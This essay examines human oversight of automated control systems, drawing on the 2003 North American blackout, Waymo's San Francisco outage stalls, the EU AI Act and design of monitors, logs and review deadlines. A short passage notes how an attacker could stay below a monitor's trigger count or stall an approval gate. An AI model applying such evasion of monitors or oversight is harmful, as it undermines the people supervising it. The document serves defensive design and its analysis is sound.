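In 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power after an alarm system in Ohio failed without anyone noticing. *August 14th Blackout*, the official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, reconstructs the afternoon in the control room of the utility FirstEnergy almost minute by minute.

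| Time | Event | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm and logging software stalls | Nobody notices |
| 14:27 | A major line trips and reconnects automatically | AEP, a neighbouring utility, calls about it, but the operators have no alarm and do not pursue it |
| 14:41 | The main server fails, and its programs move to a backup | A page goes to the computer staff, who do not tell the operators |
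| 14:54 | The backup fails | The same happens again |
| 15:05 | The first of three 345-kilovolt lines fails for good | No alarm |
| 15:08 | The computer staff restart the main server and believe they have repaired it | Still no alarms |
| 15:32 | The second line fails | Callers report disturbances, which the operators attribute to other companies |
| 15:41 | The third line fails | A minute later, an operator tells the computer staff that nothing is updating |
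| 16:05 | A fourth line trips | It is too late for a considered response |

IEEE Spectrum's *Darkness Falls* reports that the cascade ended at 16:13, after spreading from Ohio to New England and Ontario.

The alarm program had stalled while processing a single alarm. New data piled up behind it until its memory buffers overflowed. The rest of the system kept measuring the grid correctly and sent accurate data to the neighbouring control rooms. When the main server failed, the alarm program moved to the backup server, still stalled, and caused it to fail 13 minutes later. After the restart at 15:08, a diagnostic check found every expected program running, but the alarms were still frozen. The computer staff did not ask the operators whether any alarms were arriving.

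The operators took the absence of alarms as evidence that the grid was healthy. When AEP called a second time, at 15:19, FirstEnergy's operator replied that they had no alarms and so saw no problem. Paper charts on the wall were also misleading, because their pens kept drawing the last valid value as a straight line.

Working alarms might have helped. The task force calculated that disconnecting 500 megawatts of customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have prevented the fourth line from tripping. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have stopped the blackout by disconnecting part of its system. But the operators would have had to recognise the emergency and act within 36 minutes of losing the first line, and they had no simulator training for emergencies. The company also did not routinely calculate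 how the next failure would affect its grid. The first three lines had all touched overgrown trees while carrying loads within their emergency ratings.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to decisions by people and organisations, and does not count the alarm processor's failure as a cause. One of those decisions was to run an alarm system that had failed before, with nothing in place to detect another failure.

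### A monitor for the alarm path

The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a test message sent along the whole alarm path at regular intervals. A separate device in the control room sounds a horn when the messages stop. If FirstEnergy's software had sent a test alarm every minute, and the horn had sounded after three missed messages, the operators would have known by about 14:17 that the alarms had failed. That was ten minutes before the first trip and 48 minutes before the first permanent loss of a line. They could then have watched the grid by hand and taken AEP's calls seriously.

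The test has to create an artificial breach and check that the alarm reaches the operator's desk. A check that the alarm program is running would have passed at 15:08. The horn needs its own power supply and must not depend on the alarm server. Operators can test the horn by disconnecting the heartbeat signal for a few minutes each week.

Displays need a similar safeguard. On the same afternoon, an analyst at MISO, the organisation that coordinated reliability for FirstEnergy's region, switched off the timer that ran a program every five minutes to estimate the state of the grid. The analyst fixed a data error, forgot to switch the timer back on and went to lunch. Nobody noticed until about 14:40, roughly an hour and a half after the last good result. If the screen had shown the age of that result and turned red after ten minutes, someone would probably have noticed much sooner.

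### What a log has to hold

An outsider who reviews a breach months later can't ask the software what happened. The log has to contain enough to reconstruct it.

| What to record | Example from the tank | What it lets a reviewer check |
|---|---|---|
| State of the system | Both pumps on, storm inlet open | Whether the danger was real |
| Readings and their age | Depth 9.62 m, measured 4 seconds ago | Whether a sensor had frozen |
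| The controller's version and proposed action | Version 12, keep both pumps on | What would have happened without the override |
| Threshold and map versions | Trip point 9.60 m, map version 7 | Whether the software followed the rules then in force |
| Level and fallback | Level 3; valve ordered shut at 14:02:10, closed at 14:06:50 | Whether the valve met its five-minute limit |
| Notices | Manager called at 14:02:20, deputy answered at 14:08:05 | Whether the alert reached anyone |
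| People, decisions and reasons | Deputy kept the inlet shut at 14:30 because rain was forecast until 18:00 | Whether the decision was reasonable at the time |

If the record omits the threshold's version, a reviewer could easily reach the wrong conclusion. In the earlier example, a newly paved field lowers the trip point from 9.60 to 9.54 m. Leaving the valve open at a reading of 9.57 m is correct under the old value but a serious fault under the new one.

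Since a learned controller can't explain its actions as the deputy can, engineers can instead store its exact inputs and the version of its weights, then rerun it to reproduce an action. If the controller samples actions from a probability distribution, they also need the random number it used.

The log should cover ordinary operation too, since otherwise there would be no record of problems the monitor missed. For a tank, this takes little storage. Twenty readings of eight bytes each, stored every five minutes, take up about 17 megabytes a year.

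Recorders' clocks need to agree closely. Only 22 seconds passed between two key events of the Iberian blackout, so two recorders whose clocks differed by half a minute could have put them in the wrong order. Each entry also needs the time it was written. One of FirstEnergy's handwritten logs has an entry for the loss of alarms at 14:14, but the task force could not establish whether the operator wrote it then or later. If it was written then, one person knew about the failure almost from the start and apparently told nobody. Each operator kept a separate log, so colleagues would not have seen the entry.

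### Protecting the log

After a serious failure, the operator has a reason to improve the record. A hash chain makes changes visible. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different code. For each new entry eₙ, the software computes

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

where H is the hash function and hₙ₋₁ is the code of the previous entry. If someone later changes a depth in entry 40 from 9.62 to 9.52 m, the code for entry 40 no longer matches, and neither does any code after it.

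Someone with full access could alter an entry and recompute all the later codes. The operator should therefore send the latest code to an outside body, say every hour. A forger can then alter only the entries since the last transmission, at most an hour's worth, without causing a mismatch. The chain does not prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it, so it will preserve a faulty sensor's readings unchanged.

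The log must also survive the failure it records. FirstEnergy's alarm and logging programs stopped together, so its record was missing the period investigators needed. They had other evidence, including telephone recordings and data from neighbouring control rooms. Electricity Forum's *Blackout report points to Ohio* describes how they built the chronology from hundreds of digital fault recorders, devices on the grid that register when a line or generator disconnects. These recorders did not depend on FirstEnergy's servers. The tank could have a small recorder beside the valve, with its own battery and connection to the float switch.

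Logging can cause a failure if other steps have to wait for it. Line 5 of the algorithm in Right-to-Override logs the evidence, notifies people and applies the fallback, in that order. If a program waits for a broken log server to confirm the entry, the fallback never starts. The software should start the fallback first and store the log entry locally until the server responds.

### The European Union's AI Act

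The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management of road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it, so a utility that trains its own controller has both sets of duties.

| Article | Duty |
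|---|---|
| 12 | The system must automatically log events that help people to identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 14 | The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, override its output and bring it to a safe stop |
| 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and must tell the provider about serious incidents |
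| 73 | Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days, within 10 if someone has died, and within 2 for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review lists critical infrastructure among the uses for which the requirements now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, they start on 2 August 2028. Article 73 was not itself postponed, but it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed, so it will probably have little effect on infrastructure before December 2027.

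A system already in service on the starting date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also applies to new copies of the same model, so a pump controller first sold in November 2027 could be installed in new waterworks years later without meeting the logging rules, as long as its design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities, which should include many municipal utilities, have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

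The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component. A program used only to improve performance or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The tank's controller was presumably installed to save energy, but its failure could leave a town without water, so the operator should not rely on the exemption.

Two of the Act's provisions look weak for this purpose. Six months of records is too little for a tank that meets four real dangers a year, because the records would never cover more than a few of them. And the two-day deadline applies only to disruptions that are both serious and irreversible. Read literally, this might exclude a national blackout that ends within a day, although the longer deadlines would still apply if it caused deaths or serious damage.

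The new regulation gives the EU's central AI Office exclusive supervision of many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Critical infrastructure is an exception, so a provider supplying a utility would normally report to a national authority.

### Reporting deadlines on the North American grid

The main recommendation after the 2003 blackout was to replace voluntary reliability guidelines with mandatory rules. One of the resulting standards, NERC's *Reliability Standard EOP-004-4*, requires a company to report a major event within 24 hours of recognising that it meets a reporting threshold, or by the end of the company's next business day (16:00 local time), whichever is later. NERC's *EOP-004-5* (2024), a draft of the successor, keeps this deadline.

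A company that recognises an event at 18:00 on a Friday therefore has 70 hours, until 16:00 on Monday, to report it. That would be far too slow for an alert, but reasonable for a report to readers who want to know what happened across the industry. ReliabilityFirst's *Event Analysis & Reporting*, a page from one of NERC's regional bodies, notes that the US Department of Energy also requires reports of certain events. The page encourages companies to join a further programme that analyses disturbances.

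The reporting period starts when the company recognizes an incident. The AI Act similarly counts its deadlines from when the provider becomes aware of one. A company whose alarms fail to sound can therefore report an incident late without breaking the rule. Investigators should compare when the company recognized the incident with when the first abnormal reading occurred, which they can do only if the log contains both times.

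### The guidance of December 2025

The joint guidance by CISA and ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies is voluntary, but it addresses AI in industrial control more directly than either set of rules. Besides recommending thresholds for returning to conventional automation, it asks operators to:

- list every AI component and everything that relies on it;
- add points at which a person can intervene wherever AI changes control logic;
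- write the AI's possible failures, and ways to bypass or replace it, into their safety and incident plans;
- log the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of people and other machines;
- keep staff able to run the equipment without AI.

The controller needs a separate identity because, if it operates a valve through an engineer's account, the log records the action as the engineer's and a reviewer can't tell who or what made the decision. Under the guidance, suppliers should also disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, because they may have seen rare faults at other sites that an operator with one tank may never see.

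The agencies are less specific about records. They describe an audit trail with timestamps, inputs and outputs in an example where AI only recommends maintenance and cannot make changes. The description omits the version of the threshold, the fallback and the reasons for human decisions. The guidance sets no period for keeping logs and no deadline for answering an alert, so an operator could follow it without having anyone available to call at night.

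### How much the public should see

Prompt public notice lets people protect themselves and report problems. Someone who depends on a ventilator can arrange a battery before a planned power cut, and a resident whose taps are already dry can report a danger that no sensor detected. Notice also makes failures harder to hide, which is one reason the Right-to-Override requires it for the longest holds.

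A detailed log is also useful to an attacker. Someone who knows that the tank's software waits for three breaches in a row can stop after two to avoid triggering a response. Someone who knows the exact depth that closes the inlet could shut it at will by feeding the sensor a false reading. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that network diagrams and safety documentation remain valuable to attackers for years, and that even measurements such as pressure and flow can reveal what an organisation is doing. Similarly, the AI Act requires providers to register most high-risk systems in a largely public EU database, but those for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

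Logs can also reveal private information. The community centre's heating record shows when the building is empty, and a list of homes exempt from power cuts may identify people who are seriously ill. Publishing totals is usually safe for a whole district, but not for a street with two protected homes.

Fear of publicity can also discourage reporting. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that companies reported security incidents unevenly and that many doubted governments could protect shared information from disclosure under freedom-of-information laws. It recommended uniform reporting standards and stronger protection for sensitive details. An operator could abuse that protection by labeling everything sensitive, including evidence of its own mistakes.

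The operator can reasonably disclose different details at different times. People affected should learn at once what will happen to their service. Within a few weeks, the operator can publish the kind of monitor that triggered, the severity level, how long the fallback ran and what the review concluded. Exact thresholds, sensor positions and names should go only to the regulator and an independent reviewer. The operator can also publish the log's hash every day, because the hash reveals nothing about the pumps. If a court later orders the operator to release the full log, anyone can use the published hashes to check that it has not been altered.

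## Human review against a deadline

In the tank's log, the software ordered the valve shut at 14:02, and the deputy decided at 14:30 to keep the inlet closed. If the valve had stayed open until then, water rising at its fastest rate would have flooded the pump house before 14:10, less than two minutes after the deputy picked up the phone.

### Where the minutes go

A person's response to a breach has five parts. The durations for the tank are illustrative.

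| Part | What happens at the tank | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The sensor reports the depth and the software places a call | 1 |
| Acknowledgement | Somebody answers | 5 |
| Understanding | That person opens the log, compares the depth with a second gauge and checks the weather | 15 |
| Decision | They weigh the risk of a flood against the town's supply and consult the control room | 10 |
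| Action | The valve closes | 5 |

The original trip point allowed six minutes, for sensing and closing the valve. With 30 minutes of human time in between,

Trip point = 10.0 − 0.05 × (1 + 5 + 15 + 10 + 5) − 0.1 = 8.1 m

instead of 9.6 m. The learned controller would lose the use of another 1.5 m of the tank. Since it may fill the tank to 9 m even at level 1, the phone would also ring on many ordinary days.

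Even 8.1 m is optimistic, because the trip point has to cover slow responses as well as typical ones. If the manager and the deputy both miss their calls, the supervisor may not answer until 15 minutes have passed, which lowers the trip point to 7.6 m. To allow for slow responses, nuclear engineers in Britain and Germany follow a convention that automatic systems must control a serious fault for about 30 minutes before the safety case may rely on an operator.

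The tank's fallback therefore acts first and a person reviews it afterwards. The deadline now depends on how long the fallback can run. Once the inlet is shut, the danger changes from a flood to an empty tank. Suppose the town lowers the water by 1 m an hour and the highest taps run dry at 1.5 m. Starting from 9.6 m, the operator has about eight hours. If the manager, the deputy and the supervisor each take the full hour allowed for a level 3 review, one after another, five hours are left for a repair. The Right-to-Override's time limits depend instead on who ordered the pause, so a city would have to check separately that each fallback can last as long as the limit allows.

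### When the deadline passes

A review can expire because nobody responded or because the reviewer could not decide in time. The operator has to choose beforehand what happens when a review expires.

| Result of an expired review | Suitable when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the fallback | The fallback can run for a long time | A temporary measure becomes permanent because nobody has to finish the review |
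| Refuse the proposed action | The action can wait, or nobody could undo it | The refused action was the rescue |
| Resume automated control | The fallback does more harm than the suspected fault | Silence counts as approval |
| Pass the case upward | Time remains and a more senior person is available | Each step uses up time and may reach someone who knows less about the equipment |

Returning control to the learned controller when a review expires is risky even if most alarms are false. For the tank's prediction monitor, doing so would be right about 28 times in 29, but if one review in ten expired, the controller would regain control during a real danger about once every two and a half years. The rule also gives a manager who wants the controller back a reason not to answer the phone.

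Staying in the fallback works well alongside passing the case upward, as in the community centre's rule. The fallback has to keep running until somebody answers, because the last person in the chain may not answer either.

Automated programs that need approval before acting usually treat no response as a refusal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for software developers, recommends that an AI agent pause if the user does not respond, and that the approval request make this clear. Pausing does no harm when, for example, the agent is waiting to delete a database.

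In *6G*, Soldani, Nahi and colleagues (2026) at the Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile apply a stricter version to mobile networks. They propose a platform on which AI agents can change network settings. Before each change, a safety gate predicts its effects. If part of the gate is unavailable, the platform denies the change and records that a check was missing rather than failed. If no human reviewer decides on the request within a time limit, the denial becomes final.

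In an emergency, the platform may slow traffic down, isolate a component or revoke an agent's credentials without going through the gate, provided engineers have authorised and simulated these measures in advance. Without this exception, an attacker could prevent the network from defending itself by stalling the gate. The platform limits how often it uses the exception and logs each use as a top-priority incident.

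The exception covers containment but not repair. If a radio mast has failed and the proposed change would restore it, a denial on expiry leaves customers without service. An attacker could also submit so many requests that the useful ones expire in the queue. How serious this is depends on how many requests reach people. Soldani and colleagues express the share of changes that the gate's quick check cannot settle as

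p = q + p′(1 − q)

where q is the share that is unsuitable for the quick check from the start and p′ is the share of the rest that fails one of its conditions. If q were 10 per cent and p′ 5 per cent, 14.5 per cent of changes would need a full simulation or a person. Nobody has measured either quantity, and the gate is still a proposal without a trial.

### The San Francisco blackout

Refusing to act is harmless only if the system can safely wait. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, however, a car first asks for confirmation and waits for a reply from a remote assistance agent, a person who sees the car's surroundings on a screen.

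Waymo (2026) gave the following times in a 30 January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that regulate driverless taxis.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and the cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests far exceed their usual volume, and replies slow down |
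| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service and speeds up the parking and recall of cars |
| Next day | Service resumes except where the power is still out |

A total of 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 23:00. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first account. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, almost two per car. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion or other drivers' behaviour, so not all of them were waits for an agent.

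City supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports in its summary that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The summary's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis must refer to stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

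The city could not quickly reach anyone who could move the Waymo vehicles. Its dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The hotline was a second route to a human decision, but the same event overloaded both routes.

Waymo attributes the delays to the surge in requests. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. This explanation is plausible, but the delays reflect a planning failure as much as an unusual event, because a blackout darkens hundreds of signals at once and was bound to trigger many requests at the same time. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist, called it an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California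 Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

### Why a queue grows so quickly

Waymo's filing doesn't give the number of requests or how long agents took to reply, so this example uses invented figures to show how such a queue behaves. Suppose 20 reviewers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they clear 40 a minute. If 70 arrive every minute, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After an hour, 1,800 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 45 minutes (1,800 ÷ 40).

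A queue of emails could grow like this, but a queue of cars could not, because a waiting car does not send further requests. Suppose the fleet has 840 cars, and each drives for 12 minutes on average between requests. At first they send 70 requests a minute, as before. As more cars wait, fewer are driving, and new requests become rarer until they match the 40 a minute that the reviewers can clear. Each car then completes a cycle of driving and waiting in 840 ÷ 40 = 21 minutes, so

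Wait = 21 − 12 = 9 minutes

At any moment, about 360 cars (9 × 40) are standing still. The wait is nine minutes instead of 45 only because the fleet is fixed and 43 per cent of it has stopped driving. The queue builds up fast, reaching about 120 cars after five minutes and 330 after half an hour.

On an ordinary day the same team would look well staffed. If each car needed help once an hour, the fleet would send 14 requests a minute and the reviewers would be busy 35 per cent of the time. The ratio of one reviewer to 42 cars is also realistic. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one to 43, although some of those cars are off the road at any time and some of the agents specialise in emergencies.

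The model also allows a comparison of remedies:

| Change | Wait | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 minutes | 360 |
| Ten more reviewers | 2 minutes | 120 |
| Each reviewer takes 45 seconds instead of 30 | 19.5 minutes | 520 |
| Each car sends half as many requests | A few seconds | About 20 |

Halving the requests works better than hiring 50 per cent more reviewers, because it brings the load below capacity. The third row shows that if reviewers spend 15 more seconds on each request to be more careful during a surge, the wait more than doubles for everyone.

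### What Waymo changed

Most of Waymo's changes reduce the number of requests. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, the company's director of product management, as saying that cars at dark signals in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. In the model, 120 cars would be standing still if a manager reacted after five minutes, and almost 360 if the manager reacted after 55 minutes, the time between the surge and the suspension of service in San Francisco.

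Marking a region replaces hundreds of decisions about single junctions with one decision. This is efficient, but it removes a human check from crossings where the software was uncertain. The value of that check depends on how often agents told a car not to proceed. If they almost never did, the confirmations mainly caused delay. Waymo's accounts do not include this figure, so outsiders cannot judge whether the efficiency justifies removing the check.

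None of the announced changes specifies what a car should do when its request goes unanswered for too long. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from US Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says several companies told his staff that their cars are often designed to pull over if they cannot communicate with remote staff in time. In San Francisco, the problem was mostly busy staff rather than broken connections. A car could treat two minutes without a reply the same way as a lost connection and leave the traffic lane if it has room, so that an ambulance could pass while the car waits for an agent.

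Regulators have focused on the human responders. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. California now requires companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The same rules let local emergency officials issue electronic geofencing directives, which define an area on the map for the vehicles. These directives may help more than a faster hotline because officials can issue them without first reaching anyone at the company.

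### Does review make an override accountable?

Operators and lawmakers value human review partly because it seems to make somebody answerable for what a machine did. The argument has four premises:

1. The reviewer is reached while the decision still matters.
2. The reviewer understands the situation.
3. The reviewer has a real alternative.
4. A record shows what the reviewer knew and decided.

If all four premises are true, it is fair to ask the reviewer to justify the result, but the argument fails if any one is false. If each premise held in 90 per cent of breaches, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 66 per cent.

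The first premise failed in San Francisco when hundreds of cars needed a decision in the same hour, which was also when delays did the most harm. Waymo says agents usually reply promptly, and the premise may well be true on most days, but an average response time is a poor guide to whether a reviewer will be available in an emergency.

### Understanding the situation

A reviewer who is reached in time can still be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigator, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms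 were still extended. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

Human review replaced the software's safe choice with a dangerous one. The NTSB has not yet established why the agent gave the wrong answer. The companies had assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and the report reasonably treats this incident as a reason to doubt that assurance. However, one incident does not show how often agents make mistakes. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose even how often their agents intervene.

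Part of the difficulty is that remote agents do not follow a car continuously. They receive a specific request and have to form a picture of the scene from scratch. Engineers call this picture situational awareness, and people lose it when automation does the work for long periods. The tank's deputy has the same problem at 14:08, which is why understanding takes up half of the 30 minutes allotted to people in the response budget. Waymo's median network delay, which Markey's report discusses at length, is only 150 to 250 milliseconds. A nine-minute wait in a queue is more than 2,000 times as long.

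Another danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it. The school bus case was probably not an example, since the agent's answer led the car to abandon its own cautious behaviour. Bias is more likely where requests are frequent and nearly all harmless. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that users who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them, though it offers this as practical guidance, not as a study result.

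The tank example shows why an operator may not notice that review is failing. A reviewer who marks every breach of the prediction monitor as a false alarm, without looking, is right 96.5 per cent of the time but misses every danger. A supervisor who sees only that score would think the reviewer excellent.

*R-BED*, the evaluation framework that escalates when reviewers are overloaded, proposes a better test of human oversight. The operator has to plant errors among the real cases, at a realistic workload, and measure how many the reviewers detect, how often they wrongly intervene and how quickly they escalate. Having human reviewers earns no credit without these measurements, and for high-consequence systems, a team's measurements of its own reviewers do not count.

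Such tests need many planted errors. If reviewers detect every one, the highest miss rate still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

where n is the number of planted errors. An operator needs 29 to show that reviewers miss fewer than one in ten, and 299 to show that they miss fewer than one in a hundred. The tank has about 109 breaches a year, so even the smaller test would add more than a quarter to the engineers' work. A company with thousands of requests a day could run the larger one within a week. *R-BED* itself is an untested proposal, and its author does not claim that following it improves decisions.

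### A real alternative

Under *R-BED*, oversight fails outright if the reviewer can neither block nor reverse the action. A duty engineer whose screen has only an "acknowledge" button can do neither, however well they understand the tank. At 14:30, the deputy could keep the inlet shut, start the fixed pumping rule or send someone to measure the depth by hand, because engineers had prepared these options before the storm.

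A remote agent who is unsure about a bus could watch the video for another 15 seconds, but this is hard during a surge, with hundreds of cars waiting, and harder still if the company measures its agents by speed. For a question such as the one in Austin, the software could require a second agent to confirm a "No", because a wrong "No" endangers children while a wrong "Yes" only delays a car. The two agents would not be fully independent, however, because both would be watching the same video.

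Waymo describes its agents' role as advice, which the software can use or reject. This makes blame harder to assign. The agent in Michigan gave a wrong answer and is easy to identify from the log, but other people chose the wording of the question, the number of agents on duty and the software that acted on the reply. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

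Reviewers can fairly be held responsible for a careless decision if they had enough time, information and authority. If any of these was missing, whoever designed the review is mainly responsible. In San Francisco, no individual agent could have prevented the queue, but managers could have estimated it beforehand from the size of the fleet and the number of agents.

### A record that others can examine

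The school bus incident is well documented. Investigators know the question, the reply, the agent's location and the order in which the vehicles passed. They also have video from the bus, recorded independently of Waymo's systems.

The blackout shows that keeping a record does not by itself make anyone accountable. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that on 9 January 2026 a Waymo representative, citing trade secrets, declined to tell the California regulator how many cars had stalled or when. Three weeks later the company voluntarily disclosed 1,593 stops. At the March hearing it still would not say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would increase its capacity to respond. It also declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, although it had published worldwide totals two weeks earlier.

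Some of this information may be commercially sensitive. But without the response times, the city cannot tell whether Waymo had too few agents, a slow procedure or software that requested help too readily, and each problem would need a different remedy. An operator could at least publish the distribution of waiting times.

Waymo says in its filing that, without an expert examining each stop, it cannot always be certain whether the car needed an agent's help. This is another reason to log the state of the system with each request.

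### Measuring the quality of review

An operator can set targets for its reviewers as it does for its monitors. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes machine-readable files that contain an AI agent's rules, including such targets. In an example for a clinic, the median time for a clinician to take over and review a case should be 15 minutes, and clinicians should later judge 90 per cent of escalations warranted. In an example for a bank, staff should handle 95 per cent of escalations within an agreed time. These examples illustrate the format and do not report results from a working clinic or bank.

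Each measure can hide a particular kind of failure:

| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Median time to a completed review | Half of the reviews can take any length of time |
| Share completed before the deadline | One disastrous hour disappears among weeks of quiet ones |
| Share of escalations judged warranted | It rises if the monitor misses more dangers |
| Share of planted errors detected | Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases |
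| Longest wait in the busiest hour | It reveals little if no emergency has occurred |

The invented taxi fleet shows how large the second problem is. At 14 requests a minute, its reviewers handle about 605,000 requests in 30 days. A one-hour blackout adds another 2,400. If all 2,400 of those replies are late and the rest are on time, the company still meets its deadline in 99.6 per cent of cases, far above the bank's target of 95 per cent.

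The clinic's target for warranted escalations would not suit the tank. Engineers would have to raise the prediction threshold to about 4.6 cm to make 90 per cent of breaches real, and the first check would then miss 45 per cent of dangers. A low share of warranted escalations is acceptable if each review takes little time and a missed danger could do serious harm, provided that planted errors show the reviewers are still paying attention.

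An operator can rehearse the busiest hour in a drill instead of waiting for an emergency. On a quiet morning, software could send the reviewers 70 simulated requests a minute, with a few planted errors among them, while a separate team handles the real cars. The drill would measure both the queue and the reviewers' accuracy, because people can shorten a queue by looking less carefully.

Waymo argued in its filing against any fixed standard for how quickly companies must answer passengers, because staffing needs change as fleets grow and cars can handle more problems without help. This is a good objection to requiring a fixed number of staff per car, but a much weaker one to a time limit for answering passengers or cars, since a company whose cars need less help can meet the limit with fewer people.

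## Returning control to the automated system

After a review, somebody has to decide whether to return control to the learned controller. It isn't enough that the reading that caused the breach is normal again, because the fallback has been running the system in the meantime and a normal reading may only mean that the fallback works.

### A room that keeps getting cold

Suppose a broken occupancy sensor in the community centre reports that a full room is empty, so the learned controller stops heating it. The room cools by 0.5 °C every ten minutes. The thermostat takes over below 18 °C and warms the room at the same rate, up to 21 °C. The table compares two rules for returning control.

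| Minutes | Return at 18 °C | Return at 19.5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 °C, thermostat takes over | 17.5 °C, thermostat takes over |
| 10 | 18.0 °C, learned controller returns | 18.0 °C |
| 20 | 17.5 °C, thermostat takes over | 18.5 °C |
| 30 | 18.0 °C, learned controller returns | 19.0 °C |
| 40 | 17.5 °C, thermostat takes over | 19.5 °C, learned controller returns |
| 50 | 18.0 °C, learned controller returns | 19.0 °C |
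| 60 | 17.5 °C, thermostat takes over | 18.5 °C |
| 70 | 18.0 °C, learned controller returns | 18.0 °C |
| 80 | 17.5 °C, thermostat takes over | 17.5 °C, thermostat takes over |

Under the first rule, control switches between the learned controller and the thermostat every ten minutes, and the room never gets warmer than 18 °C. The second rule uses hysteresis and switches a quarter as often. The third rule slows the cycle further by requiring a full hour at 19.5 °C or more, but the thermostat meets that condition after 100 minutes, and the room is too cold again 70 minutes later. All three rules test how well the thermostat heats the room, but the fault is in the learned controller's sensor.

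### Four conditions

A better rule returns control only when:

1. someone has found the cause of the breach and dealt with it;
2. the readings have stayed inside a band stricter than the threshold for a set time;
3. software has checked the controller's proposals without carrying them out;
4. a named person has agreed.

In the community centre, the third condition could expose the fault even if nobody suspected the sensor, because the controller would keep proposing to leave a full room unheated. But the software has to predict the temperature far enough ahead. Starting from 21 °C, the room is still a comfortable 20.5 °C after ten minutes without heating, and it gets too cold only after 70 minutes.

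The test before control is returned also has to cover enough of the controller's proposals. A controller that makes one proposal every five minutes makes 12 in an hour. If all 12 are good, the true share of bad proposals could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A full day of 288 good proposals lowers that limit to 1 per cent, but consecutive proposals resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker. Engineers can learn more quickly by replaying the logged inputs from the breach through the repaired controller, because it failed under those conditions before the repair.

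A person may also have information that the software lacks, such as a forecast of a storm tonight. But a robot that needs its backup for one second can't wait for human approval. Software can handle short, well-understood interventions alone, and the operator can reserve the first and fourth conditions for breaches that are severe, repeated or unexplained.

### Amazon's eight days without automation

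After the outage of 20 October 2025, Amazon switched off the programs that manage DynamoDB's DNS records worldwide, although they had failed in only one region. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a transcript of a talk by the DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard, explains that engineers did this because they did not yet know the exact fault but knew it could occur in any region at any time. They could leave the programs off because the existing records kept working and Amazon plans new capacity weeks or months ahead. They did not finish switching the programs off until almost six hours after the outage began, and the other regions were exposed to the same fault until then.

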